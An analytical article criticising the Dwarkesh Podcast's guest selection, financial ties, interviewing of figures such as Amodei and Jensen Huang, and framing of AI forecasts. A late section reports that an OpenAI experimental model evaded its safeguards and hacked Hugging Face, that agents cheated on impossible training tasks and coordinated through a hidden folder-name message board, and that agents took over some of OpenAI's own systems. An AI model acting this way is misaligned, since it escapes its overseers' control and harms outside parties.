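# Criticisms of the Dwarkesh Podcast: guest selection, questioning of powerful guests, and framing of AI

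## The podcast, how it chooses guests, and its ties to them

The Dwarkesh Podcast is an interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. Dwarkesh Patel started it in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and he now runs it from San Francisco. His guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and many less famous researchers. Most episodes are a single long conversation, and a few have run past seven hours. By late 2026 the show's YouTube channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. Its following inside the AI industry has also brought complaints. Critics say that Patel talks to too narrow a circle, that he is too gentle with powerful people, and that he gave an early audience to the idea of a US-China race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable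 than any person. Some, including the Columbia Journalism Review, say he spreads the industry's forecasts.

The show began as The Lunar Society, named after the eighteenth-century Birmingham club where James Watt, Erasmus Darwin and their friends discussed science and invention. According to *Between Hype and History* (2026), an American Affairs review essay on Patel's book of interviews, Patel often recorded in his bedroom, and his first guests were economists from George Mason University. AI gradually became the show's main subject after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

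Money was short until the podcast began to earn from advertising. In an early profile of Patel, the financial technology company Mercury mentions support from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. In a 2024 progress update on the podcast, Patel recalled that for two years he was always about two months from quitting, and that a listener named Anil Varanasi gave him $10,000 to work on the show for six months. In the same update he called advertising "quite lucrative" and said he turned away most would-be sponsors.

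The press has mostly been admiring. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel*, an entry in the magazine's 2024 list of influential people in AI, called the show "vital listening for those working on the technology". The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel*, an April 2025 episode of its Money Talks podcast, introduced him as "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". The New York Times ran a profile by Benjamin Wallace in May 2026. Pompliano (2026), in *The podcaster letting you eavesdrop on the AI elite*, summarised the profile for her newsletter, writing that Patel wins access by mastering the material and speaking the insiders' language. She praised him as "an embedded operator who documents power from inside the room", a description a critic could also use against him.

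### Access journalism and its neighbours

Access journalism is reporting that depends on the goodwill of powerful sources, who may withdraw it if they dislike the coverage. An executive who dislikes one interview can decline the next, which gives even an honest host a reason to leave out awkward questions. In November 2025, Nadella gave Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel (no relation) an exclusive first look at a new Microsoft data centre, a tour Microsoft could have offered to someone else. Whether Dwarkesh Patel softened anything in return is a separate matter that can be settled only by looking at the questions he asked.

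American Affairs describes how such goodwill might build up, though its reviewer likes the show and doesn't use the term. The reviewer writes that Patel "rarely touches on hot-button issues", even with founders who are in the news, and that this has earned him the trust that lets guests think out loud. Pompliano's summary credits his preparation instead. Both explanations could easily be true, since a chief executive may like an interviewer who is well read and who doesn't ask about the latest scandal.

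Critics tend to conflate access journalism with three other complaints, which need different evidence. A host has a conflict of interest when he stands to gain, usually financially, from covering a subject one way; Patel has invested in a chip company and interviewed its chief executive. Insularity means drawing guests, assumptions and friends from one small social and professional circle, as when a host gets his ideas for AI interviews from a group chat with people who build AI. Platforming means giving a person or view an audience, whether or not the host agrees. Musk's February 2026 prediction that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months became the episode's title and reached every subscriber.

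A host can do any one of these without the others. For example, interviewing an unknown crank is platforming, but the host has no valuable access to protect. A host with no investments can still fear losing a guest.

### How Patel picks guests

Patel has said several times, with little variation, that he chooses guests by asking whether he would learn a lot from the two weeks of reading beforehand, not whether he would enjoy two hours with them. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, he said that influential people often ask to come on and that he refuses more often than not, because influence does not make someone interesting to study.

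Patel says a guest's fame doesn't bring much of an audience either. His most popular guest is Sarah Paine, a military historian whom few people outside her field knew before he interviewed her. He has joked that, measured by minutes watched, he hosts the Sarah Paine podcast and occasionally talks about AI. When he ranked his guests from memory in March 2025, Paine's episodes filled the top places, followed by the geneticist David Reich, then Nadella and Zuckerberg. The heads of the AI labs ranked below some of Patel's friends.

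This weakens the simplest version of the access charge, because Patel draws his biggest audience with a historian and doesn't need any one chief executive to attract viewers. But famous guests may have mattered a good deal to his income and reputation, even if they do little for his viewing figures in the long run. When Patel was asked in the same episode when he first saw the podcast as a viable long-term living, he said it was probably when he was selling advertising for the Zuckerberg interview. The Economist and TIME both mentioned Zuckerberg when they explained who Patel was.

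His way of working also makes unusual guests risky. In the Dwarkesh Podcast update, he said that he averaged one interview every other week, and that a conversation too dull to air wasted a couple of weeks of preparation and travel. He wrote that with more episodes he could take more chances, for instance on an obscure scholar who might turn out to be the next Paine or might "wilt under the camera". He released 21 guest episodes in the first nine months of 2026, or one every 13 days, so the pace has barely changed and a failed interview presumably still wastes about as much time.

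Patel chooses guests by following his curiosity, so it matters where that curiosity comes from. He found Paine by asking on Twitter whom he should interview about the Second World War, and the writer Tanner Greer recommended her. For AI he leans on people he knows. In the March 2025 episode, he told his two friends from Anthropic that the show's output comes from them "and a couple other people just feeding me ideas and nudges", in a group chat and in person. He was being generous, and probably exaggerating. Still, if a narrow circle supplies his interests, choosing guests by those interests won't correct for the narrowness.

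Patel seems to have shared some of these worries. In a passage that readers quoted from a late 2025 strategy note for the podcast, he wondered what he had learned from an interview after a week or more of research, and what hope that left for the audience. In January 2026 he advertised on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* blog for scouts to help him find guests, at $100 an hour. He wanted people working in biology, history, economics, mathematics or physics, and AI or hardware, so most of the fields were outside AI.

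### The insularity charge

Critics argue that the podcast's guests come from one circle and share assumptions, so listeners miss objections that outsiders would have raised. An otherwise warm review in American Affairs makes this case best. The San Francisco AI scene is small, and many of the leading researchers know one another from the same degree programmes, employers and house parties. All seven founders of Anthropic once worked at OpenAI. Patel's book, *The Scaling Era*, leaves out Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who calls large language models a dead end, and Gary Marcus, who has long argued that making models bigger will hit fundamental limits. "This is a community talking to itself," the reviewer concludes, but adds that there is great value in hearing it talk.

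That verdict is about a book drawn from older interviews, so the table covers the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 episodes. From 1 January to 1 October, the podcast's feed lists 21 episodes with guests and six recordings of Patel's own essays. At least three more guest episodes followed in October and November, for a total of 24, though the list for those two months may be incomplete. The table excludes the essays and counts each guest episode once, by the guest's line of work, except that episodes on subjects outside AI go under "Not about AI" whoever the guest is. A "critic of the industry" here means someone known mainly for arguing that AI companies oversell their products or are harming people now.

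| Type of guest | Episodes | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and heads of leading AI labs | 3 | Musk (xAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Noam Brown (OpenAI) |
| Other AI companies, chip makers, analysts and engineers | 7 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia; Dylan Patel, twice; Reiner Pope of the chip start-up MatX, twice; the AI engineer Eric Jang; a panel from three smaller AI companies |
| Safety and forecasting researchers | 4 | Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo with Ege Erdil |
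| Academics and science educators, on AI or on how research works | 4 | Terence Tao, Michael Nielsen, Grant Sanderson, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell |
| Critics of the industry | 0 | |
| Not about AI | 6 | The historians Ada Palmer (twice) and Si Sheppard, David Reich, the biographer Robert Caro, Adam Brown on general relativity |

Three of the 24 episodes featured someone from a leading lab, fewer than the show's reputation would suggest. Including the rest of the industry brings the total to ten, and including safety researchers and forecasters, many of whom move in the same social circles, brings it to 14, or a little under 60%. Some of the sorting is debatable. Adam Brown, a physicist who has also worked at Google DeepMind, is in the last row because he came to explain Einstein. Tao spent part of his episode on Kepler, and Nielsen talked about how science progresses, so their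 episodes could also be counted as outside AI, which would raise that total from six to eight.

The zero is the most debatable figure in the table, because it depends on what counts as criticism. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's view that there is a 50% chance things end disastrously if AI development goes as fast as it can. Christiano also wants a pause in some frontier research. It would be odd to call these views industry talking points. The table does lack critics who doubt that the technology is heading where the companies say it is, or who would rather talk about its effects on people today. One reader of the strategy note suggested inviting one such critic, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, so that listeners could hear her and Patel "disagree about basically everything", but she had not appeared by 1 October 2026.

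Patel's defenders can point to the six history and science episodes out of 24, a real commitment for a show that could fill every slot with AI. Some of these guests also took patience. In 2024 Patel left himself a note to get Caro somehow, and he finally interviewed the 91-year-old Caro in *Robert Caro* (Patel, 2026). But the share of episodes on subjects other than AI fell in the same year that Patel went looking for guests in other fields. Between late May and the end of December 2025, the feed lists 20 guest episodes, and 11 of them were mainly about something other than AI. Four of those were lectures by Paine, whose series ended that December, but even without them the share was higher, at 7 in 16.

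Interviewing a Renaissance historian such as Palmer about Machiavelli also makes the podcast broader without changing its coverage of AI. Of the 18 episodes about AI, 14 had guests from the industry or from the safety and forecasting world. The first step of the charge is therefore roughly right about the AI episodes but wrong about the show as a whole. Interviewing outsiders about the insiders' own topics would answer it better. Patel did this in 2025, when he interviewed the political scientist Victor Shih and the economic analyst Arthur Kroeber about China. He had written the year before that neither he nor the AI researchers he knew understood what was happening there.

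People in the circle disagree on many questions. The guests in *The Scaling Era* gave dates from 2025 to 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and they split over whether current safety methods are adequate. But most of them share the belief that something enormous could happen soon. Patel has said he is adjacent to the rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong that is strong in the Bay Area and has worried about AI risk for many years.

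Two episodes from autumn 2026 show how that belief can frame a debate. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) brought together three researchers to discuss AI that helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. He opened by asking for the most likely technical reason why the world of 2036 would *not* contain billions of superintelligences. He sincerely wanted to hear the sceptical case, and the guests gave good answers, such as that models might excel at everything in a benchmark and still disappoint in the real world. But the question treats an extraordinary outcome as the default, so the guests had to explain why it wouldn't happen. In November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought in Kokotajlo and Erdil expecting a debate, and found that they agreed on far more than he had thought they would.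 Even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

The last step, that listeners miss objections, is the weakest of the three. Nobody appears to have studied what the audience knows or what else it listens to, and Patel does interview doubters. In autumn 2025 his guests included Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who thinks large language models are a dead end, and Andrej Karpathy, who thought AGI was still a decade away. American Affairs argues that such guests are sceptics only by the standards of their own circle, since they dispute whether AI will transform everything within years or "merely be a trillion-dollar industry". That seems a fair description of Karpathy but slightly unfair to Sutton, who objects to the whole approach.

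Patel also seeks out objections. In a November episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he discussed replies to his essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. To his credit, he began with a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing of the kind. Jim wasn't there to respond, though, and Patel went through the objections with his own general manager, who had helped with much of the writing. Listeners do hear that people disagree, but they less often hear an outsider who disagrees respond to Patel's answers.

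Insularity can also affect how much newcomers can follow. In the 2024 update, Patel called stopping to explain things for the audience "annoying and patronizing" and preferred to let people learn by immersion. At least one reader immediately objected in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments that those pauses had been really helpful. The book addresses this problem better than the show, with definitions in the margins.

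### Friends, an investment and sponsors

Patel openly calls some of his guests friends. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, have been guests more than once, and in the March 2025 episode Patel introduced them as "my friends" and named their employer in the first minute. He used the same description for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and for the September 2026 panel of Beren Millidge (Zyphra), John Schulman (Thinking Machines) and Charlie O'Neill (Baseten). Patel thinks friendship improves the interviews. His first episode with Douglas and Bricken drew a larger audience than the two episodes with famous chief executives that came before it, and he partly credited how well they got on.

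He may be right, but it is awkward that employees of one AI company help him think about AI while he interviews that company's chief executive and its competitors. There is no public evidence that Douglas or Bricken suggested questions for the February 2026 Amodei interview or asked Patel to avoid any. Listeners who heard the March 2025 episode know about the connection, but those who start with the Amodei interview may not.

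The clearest financial tie is to MatX, a small start-up that hopes to compete with Nvidia. In the *Dwarkesh Podcast* show notes for Reiner Pope's May 2026 lecture on chip design, Patel described Pope as the chief executive of MatX and added, "full disclosure - I'm an angel investor". A few months earlier, *American Affairs* had written that Patel was free of financial conflicts of interest because he had never worked for an AI lab. He may never have worked for one, but he could still have conflicts through his investments. Pope had two episodes in under a month, which is valuable exposure for a start-up, even if the lectures were mostly about how chips and models work in general. If Patel already held the stake when he interviewed Huang in April, it would also have given him a reason to press Nvidia harder.

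The payments company Stripe has several ties to the podcast. It sponsored the show in 2024, according to Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* notes from that year. Its publishing arm, Stripe Press, released *The Scaling Era*, and its co-founder John Collison joined Patel to interview Musk in February 2026. Each of these ties was public at the time.

An AI lab has also paid to advertise on the show. The page for the September 2026 panel lists Grok Bot, a product of Musk's company xAI, under the heading "Sponsors", with a web address for xAI. In the advertisement, Patel personally endorses the tool, saying his team uses it "as a producer" to match his notes to rough cuts of interviews and pick out clips. He has described writing such scripts himself and revising them after feedback from the sponsor. The advertisement came seven months after the Musk interview, so it can't simply be used to explain how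 Patel handled Musk, but xAI has been both a subject of the show and a source of its income. Grok Bot also sponsored *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview six days later with a researcher at OpenAI, a rival lab.

The same page advertised a panel in San Francisco that October on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. The host was Jane Street, a trading firm and regular sponsor of the podcast, and Patel told listeners he expected "a truly excellent conversation". The speakers were Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and the forecaster Jaime Sevilla. Greenblatt had been on the podcast in August, and Kokotajlo and Erdil came on in November.

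## Whether powerful guests are questioned hard enough

Patel could have friends at Anthropic and sell advertising to xAI and still ask the people who run those companies difficult questions. He publishes full transcripts, so anyone can check whether he does, but it is hard to decide which questions count as difficult. Listeners often call an interview hard when somebody got annoyed or when they already disliked the guest's position, and neither is good evidence of how difficult the questions were.

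Three questions help judge whether the host pressed a guest hard enough. Did he ask a hard question, meaning one whose honest answer could embarrass the guest, commit him to something or contradict what he has said before? If the guest evaded it, did the host ask again? If the guest made a misleading factual claim, did the host correct it on the spot? A softball, by contrast, is a question the guest can safely answer with prepared talking points.

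A host can question a powerful guest hard enough even if the guest concedes nothing, since the host controls only his own side of the conversation. Correcting the guest's facts is the hardest part, because the host has to know the right answer already. If he doesn't, he can at least tell the audience so.

### Dario Amodei

The complaint that Patel is soft goes back at least to his first interview with Amodei, in August 2023. One online commenter called it great but still a little "soft", and came away with no clear idea why someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity would want billions of dollars to build a model ten times as capable as the best one available.

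Patel did get close to that question. Anthropic held that it needed the most advanced models to do safety research, and Patel asked how it could then keep up with much larger companies as costs rose. Amodei spent most of his answer on why safety research needs large models, so Patel asked again. Amodei then said that Anthropic might drop out of the race, that governments might slow everyone down, or that the company might accept the trade-offs. He thought the trade-offs were better than they looked because of what he called "Race to the Top", roughly the idea that a careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to be careful too. He offered to explain it later, and Patel moved on to another subject.

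The commenter wanted to hear that argument tested. Patel had also asked whether Anthropic could afford to stay at the frontier, which is an easier question for its chief executive than whether it should be there. But some of his questions were harder. He asked whether Anthropic could stop a determined government from stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of Claude 2. Amodei admitted that if a state made this its top priority, "they would succeed."

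When Amodei returned in February 2026, Patel was tougher, especially about money. He compared what Anthropic was spending with what its chief executive was telling the public. In *Dario Amodei* (Patel, 2026), Amodei said he had a hunch that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Patel asked why Anthropic was then so cautious about buying computing power. Amodei replied that revenue might arrive later than the technology, and that a company that misjudged the timing by a single year could go bankrupt. Patel pressed the point for more than ten minutes. He later remarked that it felt strange to be "convincing Dario to believe in AI progress", and suggested that Anthropic's plans would suit someone who thought the big revenues were ten years off. Amodei said this was not his view.

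Patel also got a useful number by pressing Amodei after an anecdotal answer. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that inside Anthropic the benefit was "really unambiguous". Patel pointed out that people in the study had felt sure as well, and asked why the company with the best coding model never pulled away from the others. Amodei then estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. That is much more modest than "unambiguous" might suggest, and listeners would probably not have heard it if Patel had accepted the first answer.

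Patel is persistent about technical questions that interest him. For example, he has long argued that AI models are held back because they can't learn on the job as people do. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* says he "has pushed on this many times and is doing so again".

Patel was less persistent about Anthropic itself. While defending the productivity figures, Amodei said that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) built a Fortune article, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, around this admission. Patel went straight back to productivity instead of asking what Anthropic had given up under that pressure, and he never directly asked why someone with Amodei's fears would build the technology. On regulation and China, he challenged the case for restrictions,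 asking whether state laws would block the benefits of AI and why China shouldn't have powerful AI too.

Near the end of the interview, Patel did ask Amodei who decides what goes into Claude's constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. He noted that Anthropic's staff could change the document at any time. Amodei described feedback from inside the company, from comparisons with other companies' constitutions, and from the public. Patel said he really liked the idea of competing constitutions and compared it to libertarian charter cities. He pointed out that real constitutions have formal procedures for changing them, but he didn't ask whether Anthropic would accept any.

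### Elon Musk

Musk is difficult to interview in a different way, because so many of his claims are predictions. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that he expected AI to be mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade. Nobody could have shown that this was wrong when the interview came out in February 2026.

Patel interviewed Musk with John Collison, whose own show, Cheeky Pint, also released the interview and lists its topics with timestamps. According to that list, they spent the first 35 minutes on computing in space and returned to it after two and a half hours. They also spent about 23 minutes on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and 18 on DOGE, the government cost-cutting project that Musk led. Both subjects could have been damaging for him. But time spent on a subject is only weak evidence of pressure, since a guest can also use it to promote his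 plans.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had to quote Musk at length in places because he could hardly believe what he was hearing. He later wrote that Musk has real technical insight but also says things that aren't true, "often that he knows are not true", and gives absurd numbers and timelines. If that is right, asking Musk to explain his reasoning is not enough, because he can always supply more numbers.

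One better method is to hold a guest to his old forecasts. Patel reminded Amodei of a prediction from 2023 and agreed that it had come true, but said he was unsatisfied because he had expected AI that good to be doing much more office work by now. A host can also use this method on a guest whose forecasts have failed, without having to win a technical argument such as one about the cost of solar panels in orbit.

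### Jensen Huang

People usually cite the April 2026 interview with Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, against the charge of softness. About 37 of the episode's 103 minutes were an argument about selling AI chips to China. The United States limits these sales through export controls, and Nvidia wants looser limits.

The argument came late in the interview. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz says that Patel spent the first hour on standard business questions and got mostly standard business answers, and that nobody was talking about that hour. This slightly undersells the hour, which covered questions that matter to Nvidia's shareholders. In the transcript of *Jensen Huang* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked whether Nvidia could keep profit margins of over 70% when the five customers who provide most of its revenue could write their own software and design their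 own chips. Huang told him that his premise was wrong. Patel then asked why Anthropic had just agreed to a huge purchase of Google's chips, and when Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", Patel brought up OpenAI's deals with another chip maker.

Patel didn't fully test some of Huang's other claims. Huang said that chip makers could clear any bottleneck in their supply chain within two or three years. Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. "The beautiful thing is you're talking to the expert," Huang replied. Patel was right to be candid, but listeners still didn't find out who was correct. Huang also said that Nvidia allocates scarce chips on a first-come, first-served basis. Patel asked why it didn't sell to the highest bidder and accepted the answer. Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, thought this account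 smelled like "straight up bullshit".

Patel opened the China section by saying he didn't know what he thought about the sales but liked to play devil's advocate. He then described Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. He asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

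Huang answered that China already had plenty of chips. "They manufacture 60% of the world's mainstream chips, maybe more," he said. That may well be true, but it's misleading because "mainstream" chips are mostly older designs for things like cars and appliances. A country could make most of them and still make very few of the chips that train large AI models. The important measure for AI is how many calculations all the chips can do together.

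Patel replied with that measure, saying that by some estimates China had about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, because export controls on chip-making machines had kept its factories on older technology. He said the gap mattered even if China could eventually train a model like Mythos, because American companies would have time to fix their software first, and because a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

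In one reply, Patel returned to the question, corrected the misleading comparison and explained why the correction mattered. The policy analyst Alec Stapp, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called this the key moment of the interview and said it showed why interviewers need some technical knowledge. But Patel didn't say whose estimates he was using, and he never said outright that the 60% referred to the wrong kind of chip, so a listener new to the subject could have heard only two people trading statistics.

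Huang then argued instead that China had so much spare electricity that it could make up for worse chips by using more of them. Patel asked how many chips Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, had shipped. "A ton," said Huang. "Millions." Huang was again counting chips, and Patel again turned to performance, though he admitted he didn't have all the figures. Patel later noted that a leading Huawei chip had a third to half the performance of Nvidia's H200. Huang said the Chinese simply used twice as many.

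Patel missed at least one good chance to challenge Huang, who eventually said that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else in the world. That is ten times the gap Patel had described, and if true, it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that China already had all the computing power it needed. Patel went on to ask how selling chips would keep America ahead, but Mowshowitz noticed the problem.

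Patel did catch a bigger contradiction. Huang had argued that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, but also that China would do just as well without them. Patel asked how both could be true. Huang said that people will obviously take the only choice they have. That explains why China buys from Huawei, but not why better chips would make no difference. When Patel asked him to acknowledge that the sales had a potential downside, Huang described the downside of not selling. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'*, in Tom's Hardware, focused mainly on the friction between them.

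### How other interviewers handled Huang

Huang had given many other hosts the same opportunity. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* counts more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer on which he had appeared since the controls began in October 2022. Almost none of the hosts seriously raised chips or China. ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and policy, favours strict controls and thought Patel won the argument, so it isn't neutral about the interview.

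ChinaTalk most harshly criticises John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary who interviewed Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December 2025 at CSIS, a Washington national security think tank. It says that Hamre asked no direct question about export controls and joked about having no brain. The transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), opens with the two men comparing their first jobs as dishwashers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson did ask about chip exports, but ChinaTalk says he mainly told Huang how much he agreed with him. Fareed Zakaria also raised the subject, and Huang told him that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips to build its military.

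Lex Fridman, whose long interviews attract many of the same guests as Patel's, asked Huang one question about China. He said that China had been incredibly successful in technology and asked how it had built so many world-class companies. That was an easy question, because Huang risked nothing by answering it. Fridman's admirers would say that this criticism misses the point of his show, which is to let guests explain themselves without having to argue.

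Patel looks unusually tough compared with these interviewers, but their standard was low. The economist Alex Imas, who has been a guest on the podcast, said that the issue in this exchange should have been the number one question for Huang from the beginning.

### The complaint that he pushed too hard

Some listeners thought Patel had pressed Huang too hard. Joel Place argues in *Dwarkesh, Lex, & Ezra* that by spending nearly 40 minutes trying to get one admission, Patel kept the audience from hearing what else Huang knew. Place can't stand Fridman's show, but he sees some value in a host who doesn't get in the way. His model is Ezra Klein of the New York Times, who in Place's view almost never objects to the same thing twice, but lets a bad answer stand and trusts the audience to notice.

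Several people in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments also said that the conversation went in circles, though most of them admired the questions. One suggested that Patel could have used the Socratic method by restating Huang's position in one sentence, asking him to confirm it, and then asking what followed from it. That might have worked better than more enriched uranium analogies, which Huang dismissed as "lousy".

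Place is right that much of the argument was repetitive. But Patel offered to move on, and Huang told him, "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it." Huang's most revealing answer came after that, when a host following Klein's rule would already have changed the subject. Patel said again that better chips meant more computing power for China, and Huang replied, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He had spent half an hour suggesting that the sales would hardly change what China could do.

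Another complaint is that Patel took sides. Tae Kim, who wrote a book about Nvidia, said Patel argued from Anthropic's point of view. Huang hinted at the same thing when he asked why Patel was so fixated on "that one company". The complaint has some merit. Patel's main example was an Anthropic model, he accepted Anthropic's account of what it could do, and he quoted Amodei comparing chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also has friends at the company, which adds to the suspicion.

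Patel responds that he argues against whichever guest he is interviewing, including Amodei. The February transcript supports this. He objected that Amodei's case against China having powerful AI was also a case against letting AI spread anywhere. He said America had been right to engage with China in the 1970s and 1980s, because more than a billion people ended up better off. He also asked whether keeping data centres out of China was worth what both economies would lose.

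Patel was less relentless with Amodei. Amodei answered that last question by saying that growth would come easily in the age of AI, but political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would not. Patel then moved on to developing countries. He would probably have pressed Huang further. Part of the difference is that Amodei engaged more with the questions and didn't call them childish. Another explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that Patel mostly believes the case he made to Huang. A host who plays devil's advocate with every guest may still not spot weak answers equally quickly from both sides.

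Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, suggested that people's reactions to the Huang interview followed directly from their AI timelines. Those who expected the leading labs to reach AGI or superintelligence within a few years sympathised with Patel, and the rest with Huang. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that Huang's case fails even if AI remains an ordinary technology. But if Krishnan is even partly right, the praise for Patel's toughness is poor evidence that he was tough, since many of those praising him already agreed with him.

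The Huang interview shows that Patel is willing to confront a powerful guest, but not that he usually does. He risked annoying the head of the world's most valuable company, and one commenter joked that Huang wouldn't be coming back anytime soon. But the episode became famous partly because it was unusual, and it concerned a policy dispute that Patel had studied and probably had a view on. Amodei's second visit is a better guide to how Patel usually interviews. He was well prepared, asked about money and evidence, and pushed back on several easy answers, but he didn't press Amodei on the remark about commercial pressure. Patel seems more comfortable challenging guests' reasoning than asking them to account for what their companies have done.

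## Whether the show amplifies the AI industry's forecasts

Critics who accuse Patel of hype may mean that his show repeats AI companies' forecasts, that he endorses those forecasts, or that the forecasts are wrong. Readers can check the first claim by looking at who makes predictions on the show. They can judge the second by what Patel says in his own voice, mostly in his essays, but they usually have to wait to find out whether a forecast is wrong.

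In 2025, for example, Patel let two Anthropic researchers make a bold forecast on his show, then published his reasons for betting against it.

### The Columbia Journalism Review article

Kyle Paoletta made the broadest version of the charge in December 2026, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*. He describes Patel's podcast, All-In, TBPN and The a16z Show as made by AI insiders for AI insiders. Paoletta argues that shows like these treated data centres, energy use and regulation as side issues in the first two years of the AI boom. He says Patel explains what the technology can do with "a sense of wide-eyed wonder".

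The four shows have different kinds of owners. OpenAI bought TBPN in spring 2026 for more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces The a16z Show, and four venture capitalists host All-In. Patel runs his own show. Despite his investment and sponsors, he doesn't work for a company whose products he covers.

The shows also treat warnings about AI differently. When Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone, All-In's hosts wondered whether he was part of a plot to bring in regulation. Two months later, Patel gave most of an episode to a guest with similar fears.

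Paoletta's main example for Patel is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Politicians from both parties called for investigations and legal action. Paoletta writes that Patel cared less about the legal questions and public alarm than about technical details. He notes that Patel compared the AI agents' secret message board to the army that Philip of Macedon built and his son Alexander led into Persia.

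The monologue Paoletta refers to, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), is a recording of an essay of the same name that Patel published in August 2026. It makes the comparison briefly, with Philip as an agent that started the message board and Alexander as the agent that took over when Philip's run was nearly finished. Patel says he wrote the essay to explain two technical reports, 129 pages in all, in plain English. He describes how agents with impossible tasks learned to leave messages for one another in folder names, until about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages. Paoletta is right about the emphasis, because Patel doesn't discuss who might be legally liable in this part of the story.

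But "wonder" leaves out Patel's criticism of OpenAI. He called AI training "kinda sloppy" and said OpenAI had accidentally given its models tasks they couldn't do. He wrote that the company "seems to have gotten lazy" about checking whether they cheated. He found a later episode, in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems, even more concerning than the hack, and pointed out that the outside investigators hadn't examined it.

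Patel also responded to the alarm. Three days after publishing the essay, he released *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of those investigators, under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." He worries mostly about what more capable AIs might do in future, so his show can take the danger seriously and still neglect the politicians' question of what OpenAI should answer for now.

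Gary Marcus had almost the opposite complaint. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), he quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to Patel describing agents as "giddy with excitement", wanting things and dying. Seth argued that this language distracts people from OpenAI's lax security and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus also quotes an investor who said that the "civilizations" were programs writing text files to a shared drive.

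Patel explained the security failures and gave a mechanical reason for the agents' behaviour: using the message board helped them score higher in training, so training reinforced it. But Seth is right that Patel went beyond his evidence. The agents' excited messages don't show that they felt excited. The wording mattered because many people relied on the essay, which Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* called the popular account that most people were working from.

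### Patel as a sceptic in 2025

For much of 2025, Patel publicly disagreed with the AI companies about how soon their products would transform work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that language models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job through experience. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to make them tidy transcripts, find clips and help write essays, and rated them 5 out of 10. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes were.

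In the essay, he disagreed with Douglas and Bricken, his friends at Anthropic. They had told him to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, able to do someone's taxes by searching their email, chasing invoices and filing the form. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a similar task by 2028. Bricken had also said that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away in that case. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

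Some readers thought Patel was too sceptical. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler attributed Patel's doubts to a "Skill Issue", saying the limitations existed only for people who weren't fully using the technology. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel on many of the points Patel raised.

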